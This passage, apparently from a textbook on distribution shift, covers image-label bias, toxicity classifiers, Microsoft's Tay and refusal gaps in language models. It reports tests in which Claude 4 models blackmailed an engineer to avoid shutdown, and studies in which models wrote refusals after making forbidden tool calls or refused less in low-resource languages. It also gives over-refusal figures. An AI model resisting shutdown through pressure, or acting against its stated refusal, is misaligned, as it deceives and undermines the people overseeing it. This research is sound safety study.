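Removing a label is the same as setting its threshold at 1, so that no probability is high enough. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, defended the decision by weighing how often people need to label a gorilla against the harm of getting it wrong. She added that with billions of users, even an error that affects one person in a billion will be noticed. Her case is strong for 2015, when Google had good reason to distrust its model's probabilities for Black faces, but weaker as a permanent policy, because the model may have improved. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist at Rice University, later speculated that Google and Apple could by then tell primates from people but feared for their reputations. If a company includes damage to its own reputation in c, it will set a higher threshold than the harm to users justifies.

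Blocking a word also doesn't fix the underlying confusion. During internal tests years later, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals, according to someone who worked there at the time, and the company corrected the fault before release. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), the photographer William Damien describes searching his iPhone for "dog" and finding a portrait of his late grandmother, a Ghanaian woman more than a hundred years old. He had edited the picture in black and white to emphasise her dark skin, and suspects that this caused the error. It was one image among several of her, so it is weak evidence of how common such errors are. But Apple could not reasonably block searches for "dog", and Damien found no way to mark the result as wrong in the app.

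No published test since 2023 has settled whether the block on primates remains. In *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, Shah (2026) reports complaints that the app's newer, Gemini-based search struggles to find photos of a monkey at the zoo. The same users complain about other simple searches, so the failure to find monkeys may just be part of a general problem with the search.

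### A thermometer labelled "gun"

Hand-held thermometers were specialist equipment until early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they became common at stations and airports. They were rare in the data used to train image classifiers, so this was a covariate shift. Kayser-Bril reports in *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* that in April 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, submitted pictures of these thermometers to Google Vision Cloud, a service that labels images for other companies' software. The service gave the label "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer, and "electronic device" to a similar picture of a light-skinned person.

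Two photographs of different people differ in many ways besides skin colour, so AlgorithmWatch also edited a single picture. It showed a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, and the service labelled it "gun". When AlgorithmWatch laid a salmon-coloured patch over the hand, the label changed to "monocular". This shows that the colour of the hand affected the label for that picture, but not how often skin colour has such an effect. The new label was also wrong. When a model doesn't recognise an object, several wrong labels may have similar scores, and many small changes to the picture could change which one scores highest.

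Google apologised, and within three days the service no longer returned "gun" for the picture. Tracy Frey, a director at the company, said its investigation had found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones" and no evidence of systemic bias. Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher at Delft who tried several images herself, thought the service might be inaccurate without being statistically biased, but said nobody could tell without more rigorous testing. Such a test would need many pictures of many objects, each with the skin made lighter and darker, to see whether "gun" appeared more often for the darker versions.

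Kayser-Bril suggests that dark-skinned people "probably" appeared more often in violent scenes in the training data. If so, the model learned a shortcut, much like using grass to recognise cows, but this is conjecture because the data were not public. His later article, *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, lists other possible causes, including too few Black people in the data and racist tagging by the people who labelled it. He accepts that no one can identify the cause without an independent audit.

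Google said it had "adjusted the confidence scores", and Kayser-Bril reports that the service afterwards showed "gun" only when it was highly certain. This is the threshold rule with a larger c, and it will make the software miss more real guns. For a photo album that hardly matters. Deborah Raji of the AI Now Institute told him that American schools, concert halls and supermarkets use weapon detectors, which could easily have the same biases. There, failing to report a real gun is itself harmful. If that harm is m, the value of withholding the label is −pm instead of zero, and the rule becomes

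p > c / (b + c + m)

With b = 1, c = 1,000 and m = 9,000, the threshold falls from 0.999 to 0.1. A school that accepted those figures would want an alarm even when the object was nine times as likely to be harmless as to be a gun. If the model mistakes more objects for guns when the person holding them has dark skin, pupils with dark skin would face most of the needless searches, while everyone shared the protection. The rule does not determine whether that trade-off is fair. A service that sets one threshold for all its customers also can't suit both the album and the school.

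Kayser-Bril's later article also describes a label that was offensive without being false. He gave Google Vision two versions of a picture of cartoon characters, and it labelled only the version with darker skin "Mammals". People are mammals, so a test of accuracy could count this label as correct. The label was insulting because the software applied it only to the darker characters, and because Google otherwise seemed to use it only for animals. Apple's software labelled the darker version "Animal", though it had once given the same label to the children of one of Kayser-Bril's white colleagues.

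### Four types of representational harm

Researchers call the damage done by such labels representational harm. It affects how people see a social group and so the group's standing in society, whereas an allocational harm deprives the group's members of something such as a job or a loan. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, describe four types that image-tagging systems can cause:

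| Type | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reifying | Treats social groups as fixed and visible in people's appearance | Sorts every face into "man" or "woman" |
| Stereotyping | Ties a group to an over-general belief about it | Tags female doctors "nurse" |
| Demeaning | Suggests that a group deserves less respect | Tags a religious group's wedding clothes "costume" |
| Erasing | Fails to recognise a group or things bound up with its identity | Does not tag people in hijabs "person" |

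*Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) attributes a fifth type of harm to the same taxonomy: denying people the opportunity to identify themselves, as when software assigns someone a gender without asking. The 2023 paper treats this separately as a harm to the individual, because its representational harms affect the standing of a whole group. It adds that a pattern of such denials can cause all four representational harms.

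Several of these harms can occur when every tag is correct. Katzman and colleagues cite research showing that some systems tend to describe men by their professions and women by their looks. Each tag may be accurate, but together they repeat the stereotype that work matters more for men. No threshold on the probability that a tag is correct would prevent this.

The taxonomy's types also explain why removing a label is sometimes a poor remedy. Deleting "gorilla" prevents one way of demeaning Black people and erases nobody, since the word isn't part of any group's identity. But suppose a system keeps tagging a Hindu bride's clothes as a costume, and its developers remove every tag for Indian wedding clothes. This stops the demeaning tag but erases the group, because the system still tags a white dress as a wedding dress and has no equivalent tag for a red sari.

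A high threshold can have the same effect. Suppose an app tags someone as a person only when it is at least 90% sure, and it is that sure for 98% of light-skinned people but only 85% of dark-skinned people. A search for "people" will then miss 2% of the light-skinned people and 15% of the dark-skinned people. Withholding a correct "person" tag does harm m, just as missing a gun does. If m is also 1,000, the threshold falls from 0.999 to 1,000/2,001, or about 0.5.

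The right balance depends on who uses the tags. Katzman and colleagues suggest that a social media company might remove some tags to avoid demeaning anyone, while the developers of a system that describes pictures to blind people might consider erasure worse than an occasional wrong tag. In WIRED's 2018 test of Google Photos, a search for "African american" returned only a grazing antelope, and "black man" returned black-and-white photographs of men. Such results erase Black people in one sense, but sorting faces by race to improve them would reify race.

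### Toxicity classifiers

Websites use toxicity classifiers to decide which comments to hide or pass to a moderator. These classifiers offend people in a different way, by treating their ordinary speech as abuse. Dixon and colleagues found in 2018 that harmless mentions of some identity groups received high toxicity scores because the words appeared disproportionately in abusive training comments. In their data from Wikipedia discussion pages, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If a tenth of all comments were toxic, 60% of those containing "gay" would be toxic. The word alone would then predict toxicity fairly well in training but badly on a support forum where people write about their own lives.

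Sap and colleagues (2019) found a similar correlation with features of African American English. As *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) recounts, models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive. Davidson and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found a bias in the same direction in all five.

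More training data would not necessarily correct this, because some of the labels were wrong. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them what dialect it was probably in. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the original labels would therefore reproduce misunderstandings, and score 100% on held-out tweets labelled the same way. Sap and colleagues later found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

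The bias still appears in models that developers can download. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English through toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the African American English tweets and 0.148 for the others. The average "identity hate" scores were 0.046 and 0.005, respectively. At every threshold between the extremes, the classifier flagged more of the tweets in African American English.

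Ghimire calls these flags false positives, but he assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless and did not match them by content. Some of the gap may come from differences in what people wrote, and another model had labeled the dialect of each tweet. Comparing sentences that differ by only one word gives cleaner evidence. The classifier gave a score of 0.68 to a sentence about a "Christian guy" pointing a gun at a lady, and 0.90 to the same sentence about a "Muslim guy". A site with a threshold of 0.7 would hide only the second sentence.

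Context matters most for words that a group has reclaimed. HateCheck, a set of test sentences that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, includes both "We fought hard for queer rights" and a sentence that uses "queer" as an insult. The four systems they tested, two of them commercial, correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but almost all of those with harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but very little friendly use of slurs.

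A classifier given one comment at a time may not have enough information to tell whether it is abusive. The same words can be affectionate between friends and abusive from a stranger, so the probability that they are abusive changes from one community to another. For a model whose input is only the text, moving between those communities is a concept shift. In 2021, Dias Oliva and colleagues found that a popular toxicity scorer rated many prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, partly because it scored playful insults like real ones.

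Raising the threshold for everyone would hide fewer harmless comments, but it would also let through more abuse, some of it aimed at the same people. Sabadin and colleagues argue that both errors occur because classifiers judge a message by its wording instead of by what it does. They tested five open systems, including two recent models built to screen the inputs and outputs of language models, on sentences in eleven languages designed to separate wording from function. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than an individual native speaker at telling harmful sentences from harmless ones. This is good evidence that wording still misleads current systems. They propose a classifier that recognises acts such as threatening someone or demanding secrecy, but it is untested because the necessary test sets do not exist for harms such as grooming and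 scams.

### Microsoft's Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay on Twitter, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman and learned from its conversations. Within a day it had posted racist, antisemitic and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company already ran XiaoIce, a chatbot in China that it said had about 40 million users. Peter Lee, then a vice president at Microsoft Research, wrote afterwards that XiaoIce's success had led the company to wonder how such a system would do in a very different culture.

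Tay's failure looks like the result of a new setting. XiaoIce had developed on Chinese services where the operators filter much of what people write, while anyone on Twitter could send Tay almost anything. Lee instead blamed a coordinated attack by users who exploited a weakness that Microsoft had overlooked. Some of the worst messages support his explanation. Users found that Tay would repeat a sentence if told to, and dictated slurs to it. A program that repeats text on request is working as designed, and such a message contains no prediction that could be right or wrong.

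Tay generated other offensive replies itself, and for those the two explanations are harder to separate. Microsoft said it had run extensive user studies and stress tests before the release, which suggests that ordinary conversation seldom led to such replies. But participants in a company's study are a poor sample of the people who write to a chatbot on Twitter. Microsoft never published a record showing whether each message came from dictation, from what Tay had learned that day or from its original training data, so the share due to each can only be guessed.

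Provocation probably explains more of what Tay wrote than the change of country does. Tay is therefore a weaker example of ordinary distribution shift than the thermometer, since attackers chose their messages to make it fail, while nobody designed thermometers to look like guns. Even so, hostile users were a predictable part of the new setting, and years of polite conversation with XiaoIce could not have shown how Tay would respond to them. The setting also made each mistake more harmful. An offensive reply in a private chat reaches one person, who may have requested it, but Tay's public replies also reached members of the groups they insulted. The same model therefore needed a much higher threshold before it posted anything.

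## Language models facing new users, languages and tools

Tay learned partly from the people who wrote to it. Current language models learn from text that covers much of the public web, so it is harder to tell which inputs would be new to them. A legal question in Swahili or a request to tidy a spreadsheet probably resembles something in that text. But developers train these models in several stages, and an input common in one stage may have been rare or absent in another.

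### Three training distributions

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This gives it most of its knowledge and its command of languages, but a pretrained model tends to continue a text instead of responding to it. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with good responses. They also train it to refuse harmful requests, either with examples of refusals or by rewarding responses that people or other models rate as safe. Developers often mix these two kinds of training, but the data for each has its own distribution.

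Suppose 0.1% of the data at every stage of training is in Swahili. Pretraining on 10 trillion words would then include 10 billion words of Swahili, which is plenty for learning the language. A set of 50,000 example refusals would include only 50 in Swahili, so the model would have very little training in refusing harmful requests in that language. Developers rarely publish these proportions, so outsiders usually have to infer from a model's behaviour which stage had too little data in a language.

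In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the company's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests that put them in charge of software, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The cause might have been a reward that accidentally encouraged such behaviour, a side effect of training for other abilities, or safety training that did not cover such situations. The researchers now think the gap in safety training was largely responsible, because nearly all of that training was chat without tools.

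One possible explanation is that a model falls back on habits from pretraining when safety training gives too little guidance. In these tests, it would treat the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and act as AIs in such stories often do. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in one scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the bad behaviour, but this is weaker evidence because such stories might help whatever the cause was.

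### Changes in what users ask

Instruction tuning can also leave gaps. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI's models. They took 479,000 English opening prompts sent between April 2023 and May 2024, and the models' responses.

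They divided these prompts by time, user and place. For time, they used 12 consecutive periods of equal size, which they call months. For users, they made eight groups based on when people first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day. For place, they used nine cities and regions, such as Moscow, Tokyo and California. They then paired training prompts from one part of the data with test prompts from another, which produced 192 settings: 64 across time, 56 across user groups and 72 across places.

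The researchers built 27 training sets and fine-tuned three base models on each, producing 81 models. In each new setting, they compared one of these with a reference model that had the same base and amount of training data but was trained on prompts from that setting. Both models responded to 100 prompts from the setting, and GPT-4o judged which response was better or declared a tie.

| What changed | Similarity of prompts | Lost to reference model | Won | Tied |
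|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The similarity score, called MAUVE, is near 1 when two collections of text are hard to tell apart and near 0 when they differ greatly. Random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96 against each other.

Seegmiller and Preum summarise these results as a 73% average loss. That figure is the average share of head-to-head comparisons that a model lost to its reference model, not a 73% fall in accuracy. A model could give perfectly useful responses and still lose every comparison if the reference model's responses were always slightly better. The average also combines very different results. Across time, the loss rate was 44%, only slightly above the 41% or so expected between two equally good models with the same number of ties. Across user groups and places, the reference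 model almost never lost.

The disadvantage of training on earlier data tended to grow with the time between that data and the test prompts. For instance, one 7-billion-parameter model trained on data from months 0 to 3 lost 53% of its comparisons on prompts from month 7 and won 30%. In a small sample that the researchers read themselves, later prompts were longer and gave more explicit instructions about format, perhaps because people had learned what the models could do.

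The losses across user groups are harder to explain. They were about twice as high as those across time, even though prompts changed the least between groups by this measure. Better training data from some groups can't be the reason, because the researchers compared every pair of groups in both directions and any such advantage would have cancelled out. The experiment's design may explain part of the difference, since the models compared across time shared some months of training data, while those compared across groups and places were trained on entirely separate parts of the collection.

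Repeated prompts may explain some of the rest. Heavy users often sent variations on a single template, so a reference model trained on their group might have learned from near-copies of the test prompts. The researchers removed duplicates, but variations would have remained. Some of the difference between places is also due to language, since one of the Paris prompts they quote is in French, despite the restriction to English.

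The researchers also measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. On average, prompts from a new user group were no harder to predict than randomly chosen ones. The researchers suspect that pretraining had already made such prompts unsurprising. If so, the models lost because they had learned to respond in ways that suited other users, not because the text was unfamiliar.

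All the models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, making them far smaller than today's leading models. The largest did no better against its reference model than the others did, but a twofold range of sizes is too narrow to show what happens at a much larger scale. The prompts are more than two years old, and the judge was an AI model with its own biases. The results apply most directly to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its existing customers' prompts and then gains new customers, because the developer of a general chatbot would train on many groups at once.

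### Refusal in chat and in tool calls

A language model that works as an agent acts through tool calls, which are structured instructions that other software carries out, such as a request to fetch a patient's record. Most refusal training teaches a model to decline in writing. This training may not transfer to the new task domain of tool calls, so a model that declines a request in writing might still make the corresponding call.

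Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half benign. Each request appeared in three versions: one for ordinary chat, one for a model with tools, and one for a model with tools that put more pressure on it to comply. Twenty fixed rules determined whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected data or skipped a required approval. The main measure was

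divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools / all requests refused in chat

The measure includes only the requests that a model refused in chat, so rarely refusing in chat does not by itself raise or lower the model's score.

| Model | Parameters | Harmful requests refused in chat | Divergence, ordinary wording | Divergence, pressured wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
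| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R | 7 billion | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen3 refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and ordinary wording, it made an unsafe call for 150 of those 289. The highest rate, 66%, was for Qwen3 alone, under pressured wording. Refusal in chat was a poor guide to safety with tools, although accuracy on familiar data often predicts accuracy after a shift. Qwen3 and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but the divergence between chat and tool use was more than twice as high for Qwen3.

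Command R's low divergence score partly reflects its low overall use of tools. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for just 40% of the benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

Unlike the chat prompts, the prompts for models with tools named the tools, so Gupta and colleagues can't tell how much of the divergence comes from having tools and how much from the change in wording. The chat refusal and the unsafe call also came from separate runs, so the experiment does not show a model refusing a request and carrying it out at the same time.

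To look for a cause, the researchers measured a pattern of internal activity that earlier research had linked to refusal. This signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and in all five a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86. But the weakened signal is only part of the explanation. Restoring it to its chat level removed only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four of the models, and 90% in Gemma, which had made few to begin with. Most of these calls disappeared because the model stopped calling a tool, and few became safe calls.

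Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for interactions in which a model refused in writing but also made a forbidden tool call. They tested six leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found such interactions in all six. Even when the instructions told the models to check that an action was authorised, 219 of about 4,500 interactions ended in a written refusal after a forbidden call. Under those instructions, a forbidden call accompanied 1% of Claude's written refusals and 31% of DeepSeek V3.2's, the highest share. When the instructions encouraged tool use, the share was 7% for Claude and 79% for GPT-5.2.

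Most of the test requests were deliberate attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. The researchers also scored only the last message, after all the tool calls had ended. A model might have fetched a patient's confidential record and then declined to reveal it. Refusing at that point would still partly protect the patient, but it could not prevent a payment or deletion that had already gone through.

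Under neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of interactions, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of Claude's advantage to its making fewer calls of any kind. Among interactions with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%. This second measure makes the models look worse than they were, because in four of the six fields tested, any call to a tool that accessed data was forbidden. Counting only interactions with a call therefore leaves out most of the cases in which a model did the right thing.

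### Teaching refusal through text alone

These studies tested finished models, whose refusal training the researchers could not control. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models extra refusal training and measured the effect on tool use. The models had 3 to 12 billion parameters, and their only tool fetched a web page. In the main test, the researchers supplied the page's address along with one of 296 harmful requests.

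Even before the extra training, the open models called the tool less often for harmful requests (8% to 90%, depending on the model) than for requests to summarise the same pages (95% to 100%). Three commercial models called it for 21% to 44% of harmful requests and at least 93% of summary requests. Some caution had therefore carried over to tool use. But when the open models called the tool for a harmful request, they also wrote a refusal in the same turn about a third of the time.

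Nawal and colleagues then trained each open model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with helpful responses. None of these examples contained a tool call, and none of the harmful requests appeared in the test. In three models, the share of harmful requests that led to a call fell substantially:

| Model | Fall in harmful calls |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 points |
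| Hermes-3 | 54.8 points |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 61.5 points |

These models still called the tool for 95% to 99% of the harmless requests, so they had not simply stopped using it. This is good evidence that learning to refuse in writing can change how a model uses a tool. The results for the other four models were less clear. Two stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, one produced garbled calls, and one made fewer harmful calls but used the tool for only 81% of harmless requests.

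Nawal and colleagues call their study a pilot because they used one training recipe and one random seed per model. D'Amour and colleagues' experiments with 50 copies of one network suggest that another seed could give a noticeably different result. Even a reliable fall in harmful tool calls would not be enough to prevent harmful responses. Before the extra training, one Mistral model called the tool for only 8% of harmful requests but gave a harmful response to 67% of them, mostly using information from its earlier training.

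The two October studies are compatible. Gupta and colleagues show that a refusal in chat does not guarantee safe behaviour with tools, and Nawal and colleagues show that training on written refusals sometimes improves that behaviour. The content of the training may determine how far it carries over to tool use. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the model gave thoughtful advice. The conversations involved no tools, yet bad behaviour in three tests with tools fell from 22% to about 1%. Anthropic has also reported that training on short conversations could improve behaviour in complex tasks with tools, once a model had learned from documents describing how it should behave.

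Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to existing safety exercises, although the tools were never useful for the task. Scores on the tests with tools then improved slightly but significantly faster during training. They attribute this to varied data helping safety training carry over to new settings, and a model that has only refused in plain chat may partly learn to refuse only there.

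### Refusal in other languages

Models also tend to refuse harmful requests less often in languages with little training data. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, sent harmful requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and reports refusal rates of about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. This order matches how much text Faruna believes exists in each language. Igala, with about two million speakers, has very little.

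The sizes of these gaps are doubtful. With only 14 requests per language, a single response changes the rate by seven points. The requests in the four West African languages were also worded differently from the English ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of language. Faruna detected refusals by searching for English phrases such as "I cannot", which would miss refusals written in Yoruba and make the gap look larger than it is.

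*AfriGuard* (2026) offers a better comparison because it paired unsafe requests in ten African languages with their English translations. The models refused the English versions more often, according to both an existing refusal detector and the researchers' own. But the researchers' detector found more refusals in the African languages than the existing one did, perhaps because it could process longer responses in full. Part of any measured gap can therefore come from detectors that miss refusals in those languages.

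*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found smaller differences. Safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English, and the difference depended on the type of harm. Human judgments overrode those of an AI judge, which makes the results more trustworthy on this point than those from a search for English phrases. The studies covered different languages and models, so they do not contradict one another, but together they give no reliable figure for the typical gap.

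Weak coverage can also make a model refuse when it should help. In *HealMed* (2026), which put medical questions to models in nine languages, GPT-4o refused 2% of the questions in Zulu and 1.5% of those in Swahili, but none in English. Among newer models, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of all the questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. A person with a medical question in Zulu is thus less likely to face a needless refusal than before, but these figures don't measure whether the newer models refuse dangerous requests in Zulu.

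It is unclear whether models fail to recognise harmful requests in these languages or recognise them and respond anyway. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) favours the second explanation, based on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 23 languages. If this explanation is right, improving a model's understanding of a language would not by itself restore its refusals. However, these findings may not hold for the largest models, which could work differently internally. A similar failure can occur when models use tools. Cartagena and Teixeira sorted Claude's unsafe interactions with a keyword search and found that in 222 of 254, its written reasoning had identified the risk before it made the forbidden call.

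### What broad pretraining can cover

Much of this problem could plausibly shrink as models grow. A model trained on more text, in more languages and about more subjects, will meet fewer inputs unlike anything in its training data, so covariate shift should do less damage.

The best support comes from tests of knowledge. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives its current models' scores on Global-MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 42 languages, as a percentage of each model's own score in English:

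| Language | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.1% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Hindi | 96.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Swahili | 94.0% | 96.9% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 87.0% | 93.6% | 96.3% | 98.5% |

If Haiku and Fable both scored 90% in English, Haiku would score about 78% in Yoruba and Fable about 89%. More capable models lose less, and the difference is largest in Yoruba among the languages listed. This is strong evidence that the best models can use their knowledge in languages with far less training text than English. However, the table covers only languages for which someone has prepared a test, so it includes Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers, but not Igala.

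The same table contains no refusal rates, and the evidence on refusal is less reassuring. Llama, the largest model in Gupta and colleagues' study, had a higher divergence than two much smaller ones. This does not show that size is irrelevant, because the five models came from different developers and their training differed in many other ways. Cartagena and Teixeira's results show that leading models of early 2026 still had the problem, to enormously varying degrees. Anthropic's experience suggests that what a developer includes in safety training matters a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5, trained with their newer methods, showed none of the bad behaviour in the tests that Claude 4 had failed, although they warn that other situations could still reveal it.

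Broad pretraining also can't supply an answer that depends on information missing from the input, such as whether a friend or a stranger sent a joke, or on a change that came after the training text was written. As models improve, people use them for new tasks, so the deployment distribution has grown along with the training distribution. Few people asked a chatbot to move money or edit medical records in 2023, when it could do little more than write about them.

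The strongest reason for doubt is that models learn knowledge and refusal largely at different stages of training. Pretraining on more Yoruba text will teach a model more Yoruba, but most of that text contains no examples of an assistant refusing a dangerous request. Better understanding might help existing refusals carry over to Yoruba, or it might only make the model more useful to someone whose request it should refuse. If a model barely knows a language, its instructions for something dangerous would probably be too garbled to follow. A model that keeps 98.5% of its English score could give clear instructions, so a failure to refuse would do more harm.

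## Training methods meant to withstand change

A developer whose model complies with dangerous requests in Yoruba can add Yoruba refusals to its safety training. New examples bring the training distribution closer to the deployment distribution, but someone has to collect and label them, and before deployment there may be none to collect. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train a more robust model on the data a developer already has. Because these methods lack examples of the new data, each relies on an assumption about how it will differ from the old.

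### Importance weighting

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled road images, 900 taken by day and 100 at night, and the cars that use the model will drive at night half the time. In plain training, night images make up a tenth of the average loss, when they should make up half. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying the loss on each example by

w(x) = p∗(x) / p₀(x)

A day image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and a night image gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The 900 day images then have a total weight of 500, and so do the 100 night images.

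The weighted average is less precise than an average over 1,000 images usually is, because half of it depends on only 100 of them. The effective sample size measures this loss:

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

The result is about as reliable as a plain average over 360 images. If only 10 of the 1,000 images showed night scenes, the figure would fall to about 40. With no night images, p₀(x) would be zero for every night scene, and no weight could correct for their absence.

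Real inputs rarely fall into two clear types, so the developer has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a second classifier to tell the training images from an equal number of unlabelled images from the new setting. If it gives a training image a 90% probability of coming from the new setting, that image's weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

The method assumes pure covariate shift, which developers can't confirm from unlabelled images. Suppose the model predicts whether a pedestrian is about to cross, and the cars move to a city where people cross more readily. A picture of someone waiting at the kerb looks the same as before and gets the same weight, but "about to cross" is now right more often. To discover the change, the developer needs new labels that record who actually crossed.

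Importance weighting may also make little difference with large neural networks. If a network classifies every training example correctly with high confidence, its loss on each one is almost zero, and it stays almost zero when multiplied by a weight of five. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments by Byrd and Lipton in which importance weighting had little effect without regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data.

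### Invariant risk minimisation

Importance weighting changes how much each example counts, but it does not separate core features from shortcuts. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, tried to separate them by comparing several training settings. In their version of the cow and camel problem, 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. If camels are as common as cows and stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass, an animal on grass has an 80% probability of being a cow in the first country and 90% in the second. The best classifier based on the ground therefore differs between the countries, while the same classifier based on shape can be best in both.

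Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) searches for features with this property. Let Φ turn an input into features, let w be the classifier that uses them, and let Rₑ be the average loss in setting e. The aim is to

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w is also the best classifier for Φ in every setting e

Finding the best classifier for each setting at every step would be slow, so the practical version uses a penalty instead:

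Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ produces the score and w is a single number that multiplies it. If changing w would lower the loss in some setting, the slope of the loss there is not zero and the penalty is positive. A classifier that gives every animal on grass an 85% probability of being a cow is too confident in the first country and not confident enough in the second, so the penalty applies in both. λ determines how heavily the penalty counts relative to accuracy.

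Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, the set of coloured handwritten digits whose shortcut reverses in the test data. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, except that the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They then coloured each image red or green to match its label with a probability that depended on the setting:

| Images | Digit agrees with label | Colour agrees with label |
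|---|---|---|
| First training setting | 75% | 80% |
| Second training setting | 75% | 90% |
| Test setting | 75% | 10% |

A classifier that uses only colour is right on 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images. One that uses only the digit is right on about 75% of both. The flipped labels make the digit a weaker predictor than colour in the training data, so plain training favours colour.

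An independent rerun, *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, reached more than 70% accuracy in training and more than 60% on the test images, close to the original paper's figures. This is much better than a classifier that relies on colour, but it took many attempts at tuning, and the results varied with the random seed. When the penalty was too heavy, the network gave the same output for every image, which satisfies the penalty but leaves accuracy at 50%.

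IRM can reject a shortcut only if the shortcut's strength differs between training settings. Splitting one dataset randomly in half would not help, because cows would stand on grass equally often in both halves. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that features which pass the test in training will also pass it elsewhere, but only for linear models and with enough varied settings. With ten input variables and five independent features to keep, the proof needs more than seven settings. They had no such proof for neural networks, although two settings were often enough in their experiments.

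Others soon found simple cases where IRM failed. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), the researchers gave each of two labels two colours, mixed 60:40 in one training setting and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than plain training, although a network trained on grey images worked perfectly. If the two labels shared no colours, colour would have identified the label equally well in both settings, which would explain the failure. Guo, Zhang and colleagues found in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM's performance could drop sharply when the shortcut was strongly correlated with the label. In 2021, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* showed that the practical version of IRM can do worse than plain training even on very simple problems modelled on the original examples, mainly because its penalty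 is much weaker than the condition it replaces.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

If developers already know the shortcut, they can use that knowledge directly. Sagawa and colleagues divided the training data into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut, and trained the model to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y)] for examples in g

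This is group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. It protects against any subpopulation shift among the listed groups.

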